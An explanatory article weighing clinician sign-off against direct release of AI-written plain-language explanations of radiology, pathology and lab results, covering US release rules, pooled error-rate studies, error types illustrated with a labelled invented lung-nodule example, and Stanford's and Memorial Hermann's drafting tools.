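# Clinician review or direct release of AI-generated explanations of test results

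## AI explanations of test results and the ways of sending them

An AI explanation of a test result is a plain-language text that a language model writes for a patient from a finished report or test result. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, take in and generate text, and they turn medical prose into everyday English fluently. Patients need such explanations because they read radiology reports that radiologists write mainly for referring clinicians. *Evaluating the Quality and Understandability of Radiology Report Summaries Generated by ChatGPT* describes the terminology in these reports as well above the level that guidelines set for patient material.

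Under sign-off, a clinician reads the AI explanation of a test result, edits it if needed, and approves it before the patient can see it. Under direct release, the patient receives an explanation that no clinician has read. The argument for sign-off is that a clinician may catch the model's mistakes. Direct release avoids the wait for a busy clinician, during which the patient is often already looking at the original report.

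### From the finished report to the patient's screen

Suppose a family doctor orders a CT scan of a patient's chest. The family doctor is the ordering clinician, the doctor, nurse practitioner or other professional who requests a test and acts on the result. A radiologist reads the images, writes a report and finalizes it by signing it. The record system then sends the report to the ordering clinician's inbox and, at about the same time, to the patient portal, the website or app where patients read their records (such as MyChart, from the records company Epic). The patient gets a notification. The ordering clinician may open the result that evening or days later, and then decides whether to call the patient, leave it for the next visit, or send a result comment, a short message about the result through the portal.

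Tissue samples go through the same process, with a pathologist instead of a radiologist. For many blood tests, however, an analyzer produces numbers, the laboratory lists them beside a reference range, and often no specialist writes an interpretation.

Software can generate an AI explanation when the radiologist finishes, when the report enters the record, when the ordering clinician opens it, or when the patient asks. The patient may see the explanation next to the report or in a separate message. *The Portal Beat You to It* (Adams, 2026), an opinion piece by the chief executive of the health-technology company Inflo Health, describes a layout with a few plain sentences about a CT scan at the top of the screen and the full clinical report underneath.

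At all of these points the model works from the text of the report and does not read the images. The American College of Radiology tells patients this in a handout, *Patient-Friendly AI-Generated Summaries of Radiology Reports*, and adds that the radiologist's original report remains the official medical record. If the radiologist missed something on the scan, the explanation will lack it too, and comparing the explanation with the report won't reveal the omission. Working from text does make review easier, because a reviewer can check the explanation against the report without reopening the scan. The handout also warns that the model may not understand why the clinician ordered the test, which can affect what the result means. Blood tests are harder in this respect because the model has only a number and a reference range and must interpret the result itself, whereas with a CT report it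 mostly rewords a doctor's interpretation.

### Why the report does not wait

In the United States, waiting for a clinician to sign off on an AI-generated explanation generally delays the explanation but not the test results. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 led to a ban on information blocking that took effect in April 2021. The law firm Reed Smith describes information blocking as any practice likely to interfere with access to electronic health information, unless a law requires the practice or an exception covers it. Since the ban began, US medical centers have generally released results immediately instead of holding them for a clinician to review, according to Suresh, Steitz and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Anxiety About Immediately Released Laboratory Test Results*.

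The rule is worded a little more loosely than that practice suggests. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the federal office responsible for the rule, explained in *Are actors (for example, health care providers) expected to release test results* (2021) that hospitals have no duty to post results unprompted. They do have to respond promptly once a patient asks, and logging in to a portal is, in effect, asking. In *When would a delay in fulfilling a request for access* (2021), ONC counted it as likely interference if a provider has a result and the portal withholds it "for any period of time" after the patient logs in. It took the same view of a policy that holds lab results back so that the ordering clinician can review them first.

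A hospital cannot use the exception for preventing harm to hold all results for a few days. ONC's *Would the Preventing Harm Exception cover a "blanket" several day delay* (2021) limits the exception to individual cases in which the ordering clinician judges that withholding a particular patient's result would substantially reduce a risk to someone's life or physical safety. Worry alone would not meet that standard. A hospital may also hold a result at the patient's request, which ONC's *Can an actor grant a patient's request to delay the release* treats as unlikely to be interference.

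State law creates the longest gap between a result becoming final and the patient seeing it. Under the Texas Legislature's act *relating to the disclosure of certain medical information by electronic means*, in force since September 2025, a portal may not show certain results before the third day after they become final. The act covers radiology and pathology reports with "a reasonable likelihood of showing a finding of malignancy" and tests that may reveal a genetic marker. The College of American Pathologists reports in *Virginia's EHR law* that Virginia now allows a 72-hour delay for similar results, under a bill its governor signed in April 2026. Reed Smith lists Kentucky and California as states that also permit such delays, and notes that a delay required by state law is not information blocking. These delays give a clinician some time to approve an explanation before the patient can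 open the report. Most other results have no such delay, and federal policy has not changed recently. Vaidya (2026) reported in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that ONC postponed its decisions on information blocking when it finished a large deregulatory rule in October 2026.

Among US adults who had a recent test and whose providers had offered them online records, 68.6% looked at their results before hearing from a clinician. Jemar Bather of New York University and colleagues published that figure in JAMA Network Open in August 2026, based on 4,982 responses to a 2024 national survey, according to Rutgers Bloustein School's *Most patients view their test results before their doctor* (2026). Using the same survey, Richwine (2026), in *Patient-Reported Experiences With Viewing and Understanding Test Results in Patient Portals*, found 58% among everyone with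 a recent test, including people who never open a portal, and 76% among people who had used their portal in the past year. The 76% is probably the most useful number for a hospital planning to put explanations in its portal, since only portal users will see them.

It is less certain how well these early readers understand their results. In Bather's analysis, 6.6% rated their understanding as poor and 26.8% said they understood "fairly well", which leaves about two thirds who reported understanding well or very well. Richwine reports that 89% of patients said clinicians usually or always explain things clearly during visits, but the two questions are worded differently, so the gap is only a rough guide. Self-ratings also miss some misunderstandings, because someone who has confidently misread a result will answer "very well". *Most patients view test results before hearing from a physician*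 (Medical Economics, 2026) points out that the survey item also combined understanding what the result showed with understanding what it meant for the patient's care.

*Don't Worry, We'll Call You* (Ross, Salmi and Lin, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 95.7% of patients preferred immediate release of their results, although 16.5% of those with abnormal results said that reading them before any contact with a clinician had made them more worried. Adams cites a March 2026 poll by the health-policy organization KFF in which roughly a fifth of US adults said they had used AI in the previous year to help them understand a diagnosis or test result. A hospital that takes three days to sign off on an AI explanation should therefore expect some patients to paste the radiologist's report into a chatbot while they wait.

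### One report, two explanations

The following example is constructed. The patient, the report and both explanations are invented, and the size of the nodule and the follow-up interval are there for illustration, not as clinical guidance. A nodule is a small round spot in the lung. The radiologist's report ends like this:

> Impression: 7 mm solid nodule in the right upper lobe, indeterminate. No enlarged lymph nodes. No pleural effusion. Recommend follow-up chest CT in 6 to 12 months.

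A correct AI explanation might read:

> Your CT scan showed a small spot, about 7 millimeters across, in the upper part of your right lung. Doctors call this a nodule. Most nodules this small are harmless, but this scan cannot show for certain what yours is. The radiologist recommends another CT scan in 6 to 12 months to check whether it has changed. The scan showed no enlarged lymph nodes and no fluid around your lungs.

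And a faulty one:

> Your CT scan found a small spot, about 7 millimeters across, in the upper part of your right lung. Doctors call this a nodule. Nodules this small are common, and most are harmless. The scan showed no enlarged lymph nodes and no fluid around your lungs. Your care team will be happy to answer any questions.

The faulty version leaves out the follow-up scan, so a patient who relies on it may never book one. This kind of error is an omission, meaning that the explanation leaves out something that matters in the original report. It is also a clinically significant error, meaning one that could change what the patient or a clinician believes about the diagnosis, its severity or the next step. Every sentence in the faulty version is true, and it reads as smoothly as the correct one and is, if anything, more comforting. A reviewer therefore has to compare the explanation with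 the report to find the omission.

Even the correct version includes a claim, "Most nodules this small are harmless," that is not in the report. The model added it from general medical knowledge, so a reviewer cannot check it against the report and has to judge whether it applies to this patient, who might be a heavy smoker or have had cancer before.

### Four arrangements

Hospitals can generate and check AI explanations at different points in the process, and four arrangements cover most of the possibilities. The first two in the table are forms of clinician sign-off, and the last two are forms of direct release.

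| Arrangement | When the model writes the text | Who reads it before the patient | When the patient can have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-off by the radiologist or pathologist | As the specialist finishes the report | The specialist who wrote the report | As early as the report itself |
| Sign-off by the ordering clinician | When the result reaches the clinician's inbox or the clinician opens it | The clinician who requested the test | After the clinician gets to the result |
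| Automatic attachment | When the report becomes final | Nobody | With the report or moments later |
| On-demand explanation | When the patient asks | Nobody | Whenever the patient asks |

A radiologist who has just recommended a follow-up scan is well placed to notice if the AI explanation leaves it out. The radiologist can also approve the explanation in the same sitting as the report, so the patient need not wait. However, the radiologist often knows little about the patient beyond the order and the images, and checking explanations adds to the work of reading scans. The review *Large Language Models in Radiologist–Patient Communication* found 28 studies of patient-friendly summaries in supervised workflows of this general kind, some with as few as three reports and one with 1,982. The summaries tended to earn higher ratings for clarity, but the amount of revision they needed varied with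 the clinical setting. The literature search was not systematic, so 28 is not a full count.

In one arrangement, the model drafts a result comment and the ordering clinician sends it. This clinician knows the patient and usually arranges any second scan. *AI tool assists doctors in sharing lab results* (Armitage, 2025) describes a tool of this type that Stanford Health Care announced in January 2025. Memorial Hermann (2026), a Houston hospital system, says that a tool built into its Epic record system drafts the comment while the clinician is looking at the result, and that the clinician can then edit and personalize it.

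The weak point of requiring the ordering doctor to approve explanations is timing. *When Patients Read Radiology Reports First* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) cites research in the American Journal of Roentgenology showing that patients now view 44% of radiology reports before the ordering doctor has seen them. In those cases, an explanation that needs the doctor's approval cannot be ready when the patient first reads the report. It can still correct a wrong impression afterwards, or alert a relieved patient to a scan they need to book.

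With automatic attachment, every report arrives with an explanation, but nobody has read the two together beforehand. *Evaluating the Quality and Understandability of Radiology Report Summaries Generated by ChatGPT* describes systems that predate the current models, built at the University of Pennsylvania and the University of California, San Diego, to translate reports into lay language automatically. If the model omits the follow-up scan from the nodule explanation, the patient receives the explanation with that error. A careful patient may spot the recommendation in the radiologist's report, which is still on the screen, but this offers limited protection because the explanation is meant for people who find the report hard to read.

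On-demand explanations are a form of direct release in which the software generates text only when the patient asks. Epic's portal assistant, Emmie, works this way. Epic says it helps patients ask questions about the clinical information in their account, including lab results, and interpret it. Reid Health (2026) announced in May that it was the second health system in the country to launch Emmie. Patients can ask follow-up questions, which a paragraph attached to the result doesn't allow, and one who asks "do I need to do anything?" may learn of the missing scan. But patients have to think to ask, and those who most need an explanation may be the least likely to request one. In Richwine's analysis, 53% of patients with low digital literacy understood the results they had viewed early, compared with 77% of those with high digital literacy. The survey did not cover AI assistants, so it is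 only indirect evidence for this concern.

### Terms for measuring errors

Comparing these arrangements takes a few more terms. The catch rate is the share of erroneous drafts that a reviewer corrects before they are sent. The residual error rate is the share of explanations that still contain an error when they reach the patient. If reviewers introduce no new mistakes, the two are related in a simple way:

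residual error rate = error rate of the drafts × (1 − catch rate)

If 40 of 1,000 drafts contain an error (again, invented numbers) and reviewers correct 30 of them, the catch rate is 75% and the residual error rate is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. With direct release, the catch rate is zero and all 40 errors reach patients. The same is true if a reviewer approves every draft unread, except that patients get the explanations later and with a clinician's approval.

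That last case is the extreme form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it needs. Hospitals therefore need to measure the share of errors caught, even when a clinician reviews every explanation. Under direct release, nobody routinely checks for errors, so a hospital that wants to know its error rate needs to audit a random sample of explanations after release. A hospital that uses sign-off can run the same audit on approved explanations to estimate how many errors its clinicians missed.

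## How often the explanations are wrong

The best overall estimate of how often AI explanations are wrong covers only radiology. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) pooled 38 studies with a total of 12,922 simplified reports. It estimated the rate of any error at 7.2% and the rate of clinically significant errors at 0.9%. The 7.2% is a fair guide to the models of 2022 to 2025, but the 0.9% comes from only two studies, and a later trial in cancer patients found severe errors more than four times as often.

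### Kinds of error

Researchers use different names for the errors, but most fall into four kinds. The invented examples below use the earlier lung nodule report, with its indeterminate nodule in the right upper lobe and its recommended follow-up CT.

| Kind of error | Faulty explanation of the nodule report |
|---|---|
| False statement | "The scan found a small spot in your left lung." |
| Omission | No mention of the follow-up CT |
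| Unsupported addition | "The spot has not grown since your last scan." (The report mentions no earlier scan.) |
| Wrong degree of certainty or urgency | "The spot is harmless." |

Garg, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Development and expert radiologist validation of a custom pipeline*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 CT reports of patients with colorectal cancer in New Delhi. One explanation falsely presented thickening left over from surgery as a return of the cancer. Another, in Hindi, included the mistaken assumption that the patient had had an operation. Researchers usually call an unsupported addition like this a hallucination.

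Errors of degree are harder to identify, because each word may be defensible. In *Evaluating the Quality and Understandability of Radiology Report Summaries Generated by ChatGPT*, four neuroradiologists at the University of Colorado compared 30 explanations with the original reports. They objected to "a bit below average" as a description of a brain volume at the 6th percentile. They also thought the explanations gave too much weight to mild sinus disease and kidney cysts, and too little to blocked arteries and compressed nerve roots.

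Deciding whether an addition is an error can also take some work. *Evaluating the Accuracy and Safety of Patient-friendly Complete Radiology Reports* (Serna, Sohn and Yu) includes a sample output in which the model gives the size of an aortic aneurysm as about 50 mm. The matching paragraph of the original report has no measurement. The number may come from another part of the report, so a reviewer would have to check the rest of it before deciding that the model had made the number up.

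Hallucination was the main worry at first. *ChatGPT Makes Medicine Easy to Swallow* (2022), an early test of the first public ChatGPT, treated it as intrinsic to language models, and speculated that better prompts and medical versions of the model might fix misread terms and imprecise language. Most later studies that counted both omissions and inventions found more omissions. The Colorado radiologists found missing findings but no invented ones. *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* (2026) covers a related task, in which a model sorts reports into templates instead of rewriting them for patients. Residents flagged unsupported content in 1.0% of X-ray reports and 1.5% of CT reports. Among the 100 outputs with the lowest text-similarity scores, the main error was incomplete transcription in 63 and hallucination in 4.

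### What the pooled figures rest on

Alabed and colleagues got the 7.2% figure (95% confidence interval 5.1% to 10.0%) by combining 13 studies that counted explanations with inaccurate, missing or fabricated information. In a plain count, 353 of the 7,774 reports, or 4.5%, had an error. The combined rate is higher because the pooling method gives small studies more weight than their size alone would, and the small studies evidently had higher error rates. Alabed and colleagues also warn that results varied a great deal between studies, which differed in type of scan, severity of disease, model and rating method. A hospital that does mostly routine X-rays should not expect the same rate as a cancer center.

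The 0.9% error rate (confidence interval 0.6% to 1.5%) comes from 38 errors in 4,037 reports, which appear to combine two studies. In *Patient-Readable Radiology Report Summaries Generated via Large Language Model* (Sterling, Brann and colleagues, 2024), eight physicians checked 1,982 explanations and judged all but 15 safe. In *Patient-centered radiology reports with generative artificial intelligence* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2024), the model wrote a summary, a patient-friendly version and a set of recommendations for each of 685 spine MRI reports. The paper reports hallucinations in 1.12% of these 2,055 texts, or 23. Together, the two studies give exactly 38 errors in 4,037 texts.

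If that reading is right, the 0.9% is a weak basis for a decision about direct release. Both studies used GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old, and about a third of the texts were not patient explanations. The figure also includes only the hallucinations from Park and colleagues, who separately reported potentially harmful translations at 7.4%. Including those would at least double the pooled rate. The other study came from Vital, a company working on summaries of this kind, where Sterling was director of clinical innovation and research. The true rate could still be close to 1%, but a vendor who quotes "under 1%" is relying on these two studies.

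### Severe errors in the Munich trial

*A Prospective Controlled Trial of Large Language Model-based Simplification* (2025) reports a more worrying figure. Philipp Prucker of the Technical University of Munich and colleagues enrolled 200 adults with cancer having routine CT scans to track their disease, and alternately assigned them to receive either the standard report or a version simplified by Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. A radiologist had to review every simplified version.

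The ASCO Post's news article *AI Simplifies Patients' Comprehension of CT Reports* (2025) gave factual errors in 6% of the simplified reports and omissions in 7%, "4% of which were severe in both cases". According to the abstract of the paper it covers, the 4% is a share of all simplified reports, although the article's wording could also mean 4% of the errors, which would be almost none.

| Kind of error | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Total |
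|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 0% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| Omission | 2% | 1% | 4% | 7% |
| Inappropriate addition | 1% | 2% | 0% | 3% |

Most of the factual errors were severe, and so were more than half of the omissions. The simplified group had 100 patients, so each percentage point is about one report. One report may count in more than one row, so between 4 and 8 of the 100 had a severe error, and between 7 and 16 had an error of any kind.

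The total error rate is roughly in line with the pooled 7.2%, but the severe error rate, 4 in 100, is well above 0.9%. Chance could explain much of that difference, because a sample this small is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 10%. The type of report probably matters too. A CT report that tracks cancer compares many spots with earlier scans, and a mistake about whether one has grown changes the whole message. A normal chest X-ray report offers far fewer chances for such a serious mistake.

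The Colorado percentages are shares of radiologists' responses, not of explanations. Four radiologists each rated all 30 explanations, giving 120 responses to each question. In 5% of responses, the radiologist found relevant information missing, in 12% too much emphasis on minor findings, and in 18% too little emphasis on significant ones. In 10%, the radiologist thought the explanation might lead a patient to a wrong conclusion. The six responses reporting missing information could refer to six faulty explanations or only two, so the 5% shouldn't be compared directly with the 7.2%. GPT-4 generated the explanations in October 2023, and radiologists reported problems with emphasis even though the prompt had told the model to represent the severity of abnormalities accurately "without downplaying or exaggerating".

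The Colorado team also measured how well patients understand a report without an explanation, which most accuracy studies leave out. Four patient volunteers named the main point of each report. Their answers matched the radiologist's in 60% of cases after they read the report alone and in 74% after they read the explanation. In 6% of cases, the explanation moved them further from the radiologist's answer. Four volunteers are too few to generalize from, but an error rate of 7% is less worrying if patients misunderstand the original reports much more often than that.

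### Accurate, but not fit to release

Clinicians in the pooled studies rated the explanations 4.45 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.53 for completeness. They gave lower ratings for suitability for release to patients (3.93) and absence of potential harm (3.79).

Part of this gap may come from the mix of studies. The accuracy score draws on 27 studies, the release score on three and the harm score on six, most of them very small. The lowest harm score, 2.5, came from *ChatGPT Makes Medicine Easy to Swallow*, in which 15 radiologists judged simplified versions of three reports. The confidence intervals for release and harm are wide enough to include 4.45.

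The rest of the gap is probably real, because rating accuracy and deciding on release are different tasks. A clinician rating accuracy judges how much of the text is right, so one missing sentence lowers the score only a little. Deciding on release means considering what the patient might do after reading the text with nobody there to correct a wrong impression. The nodule explanation that left out the follow-up scan contained only true sentences, so a clinician might give it 4 for accuracy and still refuse to send it. Alabed and colleagues similarly attribute the lower scores to concern about errors, oversimplification, and anxiety in patients who read results without context.

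Tasneem, van der Pol and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for lay summaries of radiology reports*, had two radiology fellows rate five models' explanations of 100 chest X-ray reports. The fellows judged both accuracy and whether they would be comfortable giving the explanations to patients unsupervised, so the two measures can be compared within one study. GPT-4 scored highest for accuracy, at 98%, yet both fellows were comfortable releasing its explanations in fewer than 30% of cases. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest release figure, at 71%. These percentages somewhat understate the fellows' willingness, since both had to agree and one of them often chose the neutral answer, but that can't easily explain the large gap between Gemini and GPT-4. The models used different prompts, and something in the resulting texts that the accuracy score didn't measure affected whether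 the fellows would release them. A hospital choosing a model should therefore ask its own clinicians both whether the explanation is accurate and whether they would send it as it stands.

### Newer models and other kinds of results

Newer models probably make fewer errors. In the pooled studies, clinicians rated GPT-4's accuracy at 4.77 and GPT-3.5's at 4.09. Garg and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that 3 in 100 explanations were inaccurate and 8 in 100 needed edits before release. None omitted a finding that was relevant to the cancer or required action.

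The error rate in the same study depends heavily on what counts as an error. The explanations omitted minor incidental findings in 39% of cases, including kidney cysts and small numbers of lung lesions. Garg and colleagues had designed the tool to leave out such details to make the explanations easier to read, and they classed the omissions as having low clinical impact. A stricter hospital could count some of them as errors, and its error rate for the same texts would be several times higher.

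The error rate also depends on whether errors are counted per finding or per report. Serna and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3-mini on 20 synthetic reports containing 99 findings. With each of three prompts, the explanation of one finding contained a clinically significant hallucination, which is about 1% of findings but 5% of reports. Hospitals need the rate per report because patients receive whole explanations, but a vendor's brochure may well give the rate per finding.

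Like many studies from 2026, *Improving patient understanding of oncology imaging* (Ribeiro, Husson and colleagues, 2026) tested an older model. It used GPT-4 on 60 cancer CT reports at the Royal Marsden, a specialist hospital in London. In their comments, radiologists and patient representatives identified 28 incorrect statements and 10 cases of missing information. These are counts of comments, so they don't convert into an error rate. Radiologists rated short summaries as more factually correct than full-length versions for lung cancer reports, but rated the full-length versions higher for colorectal cancer reports. A prompt that works for one type of report may therefore do worse on another, even with the same model.

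The newest model in these studies of patient explanations is GPT-5, from 2025. According to the radiology-technology company RT Medical, researchers at Emory University used it to write explanations for 100 patients, and radiologists edited each one before patients received it. The radiologists removed an average of about 25 words per explanation and added almost none. This suggests they seldom saw a need to add missing information, but they may have been cutting padding, hallucinations or both, so the figures do not give an error rate. A model released in 2026 will probably have an error rate below the pooled 7.2%, but a hospital would need to measure the difference on its own reports.

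Alabed and colleagues included only radiology, so their pooled figures don't directly estimate how often explanations of pathology and laboratory results are wrong. The radiology rates are a reasonable first guess for pathology reports, which are also written by specialists. They are a poor guess for blood tests, where the model often has to interpret a number with no accompanying text. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, accuracy was 98% for factual explanations and 82% for interpretive ones. If accuracy drops similarly for laboratory results, explanations of them will be wrong considerably more often than explanations of scans.

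The same work is evidence against relying on a model to flag its own doubtful texts for a human to check. GPT-4o mini rated its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher in 93.8% of its safety-critical errors, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 61.5%.

### What the rates mean for 100,000 reports a year

At the pooled rates, a hospital system that produces AI explanations for 100,000 imaging reports a year would have about 7,200 explanations with an error and about 900 with a clinically significant error, or roughly 17 of the latter a week. The rates in the other studies would give quite different totals.

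| Basis for the estimate | Rate | Explanations affected per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any error, Alabed and colleagues | 7.2% (5.1% to 10.0%) | 7,200 (5,100 to 10,000) |
| Clinically significant error, Alabed and colleagues | 0.9% (0.6% to 1.5%) | 900 (600 to 1,500) |
| Inaccurate explanation, Garg and colleagues | 3% | 3,000 |
| Severe error, Munich trial | 4% to 8% | 4,000 to 8,000 |

The last two rows each extrapolate from 100 cancer reports, and a general hospital would probably see fewer severe errors than the Munich figure implies. For planning, 900 is better treated as a low estimate than a midpoint, at least until the hospital has audited its own explanations.

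With direct release, all 900 significant errors would go out, although some patients wouldn't open the explanation and others would hear the correct version from their doctor. If clinicians had to sign off on each explanation first, 225 errors would still go out if they caught 75% of them, and 630 if they caught 30%.

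## Clinician sign-off: who reviews the draft and how hospitals have set it up

Sign-off catches more or fewer errors depending partly on who reviews the drafts. The radiologist or pathologist who wrote the report can best judge whether the explanation is faithful to it, but the ordering clinician is better placed to tell whether it suits the patient. Stanford Health Care and Memorial Hermann, which both use AI explanations in routine care, have the ordering clinician approve them. Research teams at Emory University and in Munich had radiologists review the drafts instead. None of these projects had both kinds of reviewer check the same drafts, so the choice between them is still based mostly on reasoning rather than evidence.

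### What each reviewer knows

The two reviewers might edit the invented nodule explanation differently. A radiologist who knows little about the patient might delete the model's added sentence, "Most nodules this small are harmless," because they can't vouch for it. A family doctor who knows that the patient has never smoked might keep it and add that they have already booked the follow-up scan for March. If the patient has had cancer before, the same doctor might phone instead of sending the message.

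Knowing a patient's treatment history matters a great deal in cancer care. Justin Honce, a neuroradiologist at the Colorado hospital system UCHealth, points out in UCHealth's *Can AI translations of medical test results reduce confusion and anxiety* (2025) that a growing cancer and the after-effects of treatment can look very similar on a scan. A radiologist may therefore be satisfied with an explanation that an oncologist, who knows the whole treatment history, would want to change before the patient reads it.

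UCHealth planned a study of patients at the University of Colorado Cancer Center in which radiologists would check the AI explanations for accuracy, oncologists would assess them from their own perspective, and patients would review them too. Having two clinicians review every explanation would be expensive in daily practice, and patients would have to wait for the slower reviewer. But the design is worth copying as a trial. A hospital could have both clinicians check a few hundred drafts, and if the oncologists rarely change what the radiologists have approved, it can use radiologists alone.

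A specialist who rereads their own report may also find a mistake in it that an ordering clinician would not see by comparing the report with the AI explanation. The closest evidence comes from face-to-face consultations. *The Third Reader* (Mirza, 2026), an opinion piece by a University of Michigan pathologist, cites a series of 59 cancer patients who met their pathologist at a Tel Aviv hospital. The hospital sent one case in five for internal pathology revision, and three patients' treatment plans changed. Checking a paragraph of AI text takes much less thought than a consultation, so sign-off would probably turn up far fewer such mistakes.

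The clinician who reviews the draft may not know the patient. One Stanford doctor found AI drafts "particularly useful when covering another MD's inbox", and a doctor covering for a colleague may never have met the patient. Ordering clinicians also vary in how well they can check a specialized report. A family doctor will spot a missing follow-up scan more easily than a subtle error about a tumor's type.

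They are also often late. At one large cancer center, according to Mirza, patients viewed three quarters of their results before the ordering clinician had opened them, compared with the 44% of radiology reports mentioned earlier. The ordering clinician's knowledge is therefore most valuable at cancer centers, where patients are also most likely to read the report before they can benefit from it.

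Explanations in other languages may need a third kind of reviewer, because a radiologist who reads only English can check the English draft but not its translation. *Large Language Models in Radiologist–Patient Communication* recommends that a bilingual clinician or the radiology department sign off on translated reports. In one multicenter study that the review covers, experts gave AI translations into French and Spanish a median score of 4.5 out of 5, and translations into Russian 4.0.

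### Who answers the patient's questions, and who gets paid

Patients often have questions after reading an explanation, and they usually send them to the ordering clinician. Radiologists and pathologists seldom have contact with patients afterwards. Mirza describes a study of clinics at four institutions where pathologists met patients. The electronic records did not let patients message a pathologist, and the scheduling systems could not book an appointment with one. Yet in a separate Michigan survey, 85% of cancer patients were interested in meeting the pathologist who had made their diagnosis.

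US insurers generally pay specialists to interpret tests and ordering clinicians to see patients, and they rarely pay either one extra for a portal message explaining a result. But an ordering clinician saves time when a clear explanation prevents a follow-up question, because they would have had to answer it. A radiologist who checks the same explanation does extra work without saving that time. A hospital that wants specialists to sign off will probably have to pay for the work or set aside hours for it. Billing was another unsolved problem at the four pathology clinics.

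There is also a shortage of specialists to do it. Mirza cites a federal projection that the supply of pathologists will fall by 7% by 2037 while demand for them rises by 16%. In radiology, Alabed and colleagues consider it impractical in most settings for radiologists to write patient versions by hand on top of their usual reports. If a model writes the draft, radiologists check it instead, but Honce calls the checking "very time-consuming" too, and in June 2025 did not expect health systems to adopt AI explanations of complex radiology reports any time soon. Stanford was already using AI to draft explanations of imaging results by then, but the ordering clinicians reviewed them.

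On balance, the ordering clinician is the easier choice of reviewer for routine results, because many already write result comments and a draft replaces that work. The argument for specialist review is stronger when the report is hard to interpret and a small change in wording could mislead.

### Stanford's drafting tool

Stanford Health Care built its own tool inside its Epic record system and began with primary care. Shah, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician Perspectives on AI-Generated Drafts of Patient Test Result Explanations*, describe a trial of it from January to March 2025. It works like this:

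1. A laboratory, imaging or pathology result arrives in the record, and the patient can open it in the portal.
2. The tool passes the result to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, with a set of prompts. The model drafts a short plain-language comment for that patient.
3. The clinician reads the draft and edits it if necessary. The clinician can also ignore it, and write a comment from scratch or none at all.
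4. The clinician sends the finished comment through the portal.

Stanford picked this model because it was fast, followed the prompts closely and wrote drafts that resembled clinicians' own comments. Shah and colleagues do not cite an error rate as a reason, and their study did not measure one.

Christopher Sharp, Stanford's chief medical information officer, explained in CAP Today's *Stanford clinicians use AI to draft lab test result comments* (2025) that clinicians are solely responsible for the accuracy of what they send. Stanford therefore tells them clearly that a model wrote the draft and what types of error to look for.

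The hospital expanded the tool in steps. According to Armitage, ten primary care doctors tried it for a month, and 24 then used a revised version for two more months. CAP Today reports about 40 doctors in the first pilot, perhaps because it counted differently. About half of them consistently used the tool as intended, and the rest wrote their own comments or sent none. Sharp considered that a success for an optional tool, and by June 2025 about 300 primary care clinicians were using it.

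In the trial, 244 clinicians used the tool at least once, and 93 of them (38%) answered a survey after four or eight weeks.

| Clinician's view | Agreed, out of 93 |
|---|---|
| The tool is easy to use | 79 (85%) |
| I expect to use it long term | 77 (83%) |
| It is useful for laboratory results | 67 (72%) |
| It produces higher-quality explanations | 67 (72%) |
| It makes me more efficient | 66 (71%) |
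| It is useful for imaging results | 59 (63%) |
| I use it frequently | 54 (58%) |
| It is ready for broad use | 50 (54%) |
| I feel motivated to send comments more often | 39 (42%) |

These figures probably make the tool look better than it is, because clinicians who gave up on it had less reason to respond. If none of the 151 who didn't respond used it frequently, the share of frequent users would be 22% instead of 58%. The true figure is likely in between.

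The respondents' written remarks were less favorable on accuracy. Of 16 remarks about it, 13 were negative, as were 6 of 11 about completeness. Several respondents complained that the drafts skipped some laboratory tests or explained them incorrectly. All three remarks specifically about the tool's usefulness for laboratory results were negative, while two of the three about imaging were positive. This fits the earlier point that a model has to infer more from a blood test than from a radiologist's report. Yet more respondents rated the tool useful for laboratory results than for imaging, possibly because primary care clinicians handle so many routine blood tests that even an imperfect draft helps.

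The clinicians evidently noticed some errors, since they complained about them. Their remarks cannot show how many errors they missed.

Respondents thought the tool saved them a median of 1.1 minutes per result, although answers ranged from 5 minutes saved to 3.3 minutes lost. One respondent already had a "dotphrase", a saved block of text that a clinician inserts with a short code, and found that the AI draft took longer. Another found that the drafts did not sound like their own writing, and still edited them for clarity.

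Patients may benefit more from getting more comments than from the time clinicians save. One clinician admitted to often having left results without a comment that the drafts now covered, and 42% of respondents felt motivated to comment more often. If clinicians do comment more, more patients would get an explanation, but clinicians could spend as long on comments overall even though each one takes less time.

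Results that arrive in stages caused a more practical problem. A single order may include several blood tests that finish at different times. When a new result came in, the tool drafted the comment again, even though the clinician had already commented on the earlier results. Users asked for drafts that update as results come in. They also asked for more context from recent visit notes, which should make the drafts more relevant but would give the reviewer another document to check them against.

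### Epic's Art at Memorial Hermann

A hospital that builds its own tool, as Stanford did, has to maintain it. Epic sells a ready-made alternative, an AI assistant for clinicians called Art. It drafts comments on laboratory and imaging results in In Basket, Epic's inbox for clinicians. Memorial Hermann first tried this feature in an "innovation clinic" in December 2025 and then expanded it across the system.

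By September 2026, Art had helped the hospital's staff write more than 55,000 messages. When clinicians started with Art's draft, they saved an average of nine seconds per comment, and their patients sent 32% fewer follow-up messages about test results. These figures come from the hospital's press release and a nearly identical announcement by Epic, which sells Art. In these announcements, neither organization explains how it measured the time or which messages it compared.

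The drafts may not have caused the 32% difference, because clinicians decided for themselves when to start with a draft and may have chosen the easier results. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of normal results and 30% of abnormal ones lead to a follow-up message, and that the drafts make no difference. If 80% of the results with drafts are normal, 14% of them will lead to a message. If only half of the results without drafts are normal, 20% will. The drafts would then appear to cut messages by 30%.

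The bias could also be in the opposite direction if clinicians save the drafts for results that are hard to explain. The only other evidence is an anecdote from Stanford, where one clinician had cut back on AI drafts because patients replied to them with more questions. A hospital could settle the question by offering drafts for a random half of results and comparing the number of messages that follow each half.

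Saving nine seconds per message is modest, adding up to about 140 hours over 55,000 messages, across a large hospital system and roughly nine months. It is also much less than the 1.1 minutes that Stanford's clinicians thought they saved. The tools and clinicians differed, but people often misjudge how long a task takes them, so a hospital should plan with timings from its own record system instead of a survey.

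### Radiologists as reviewers at Emory

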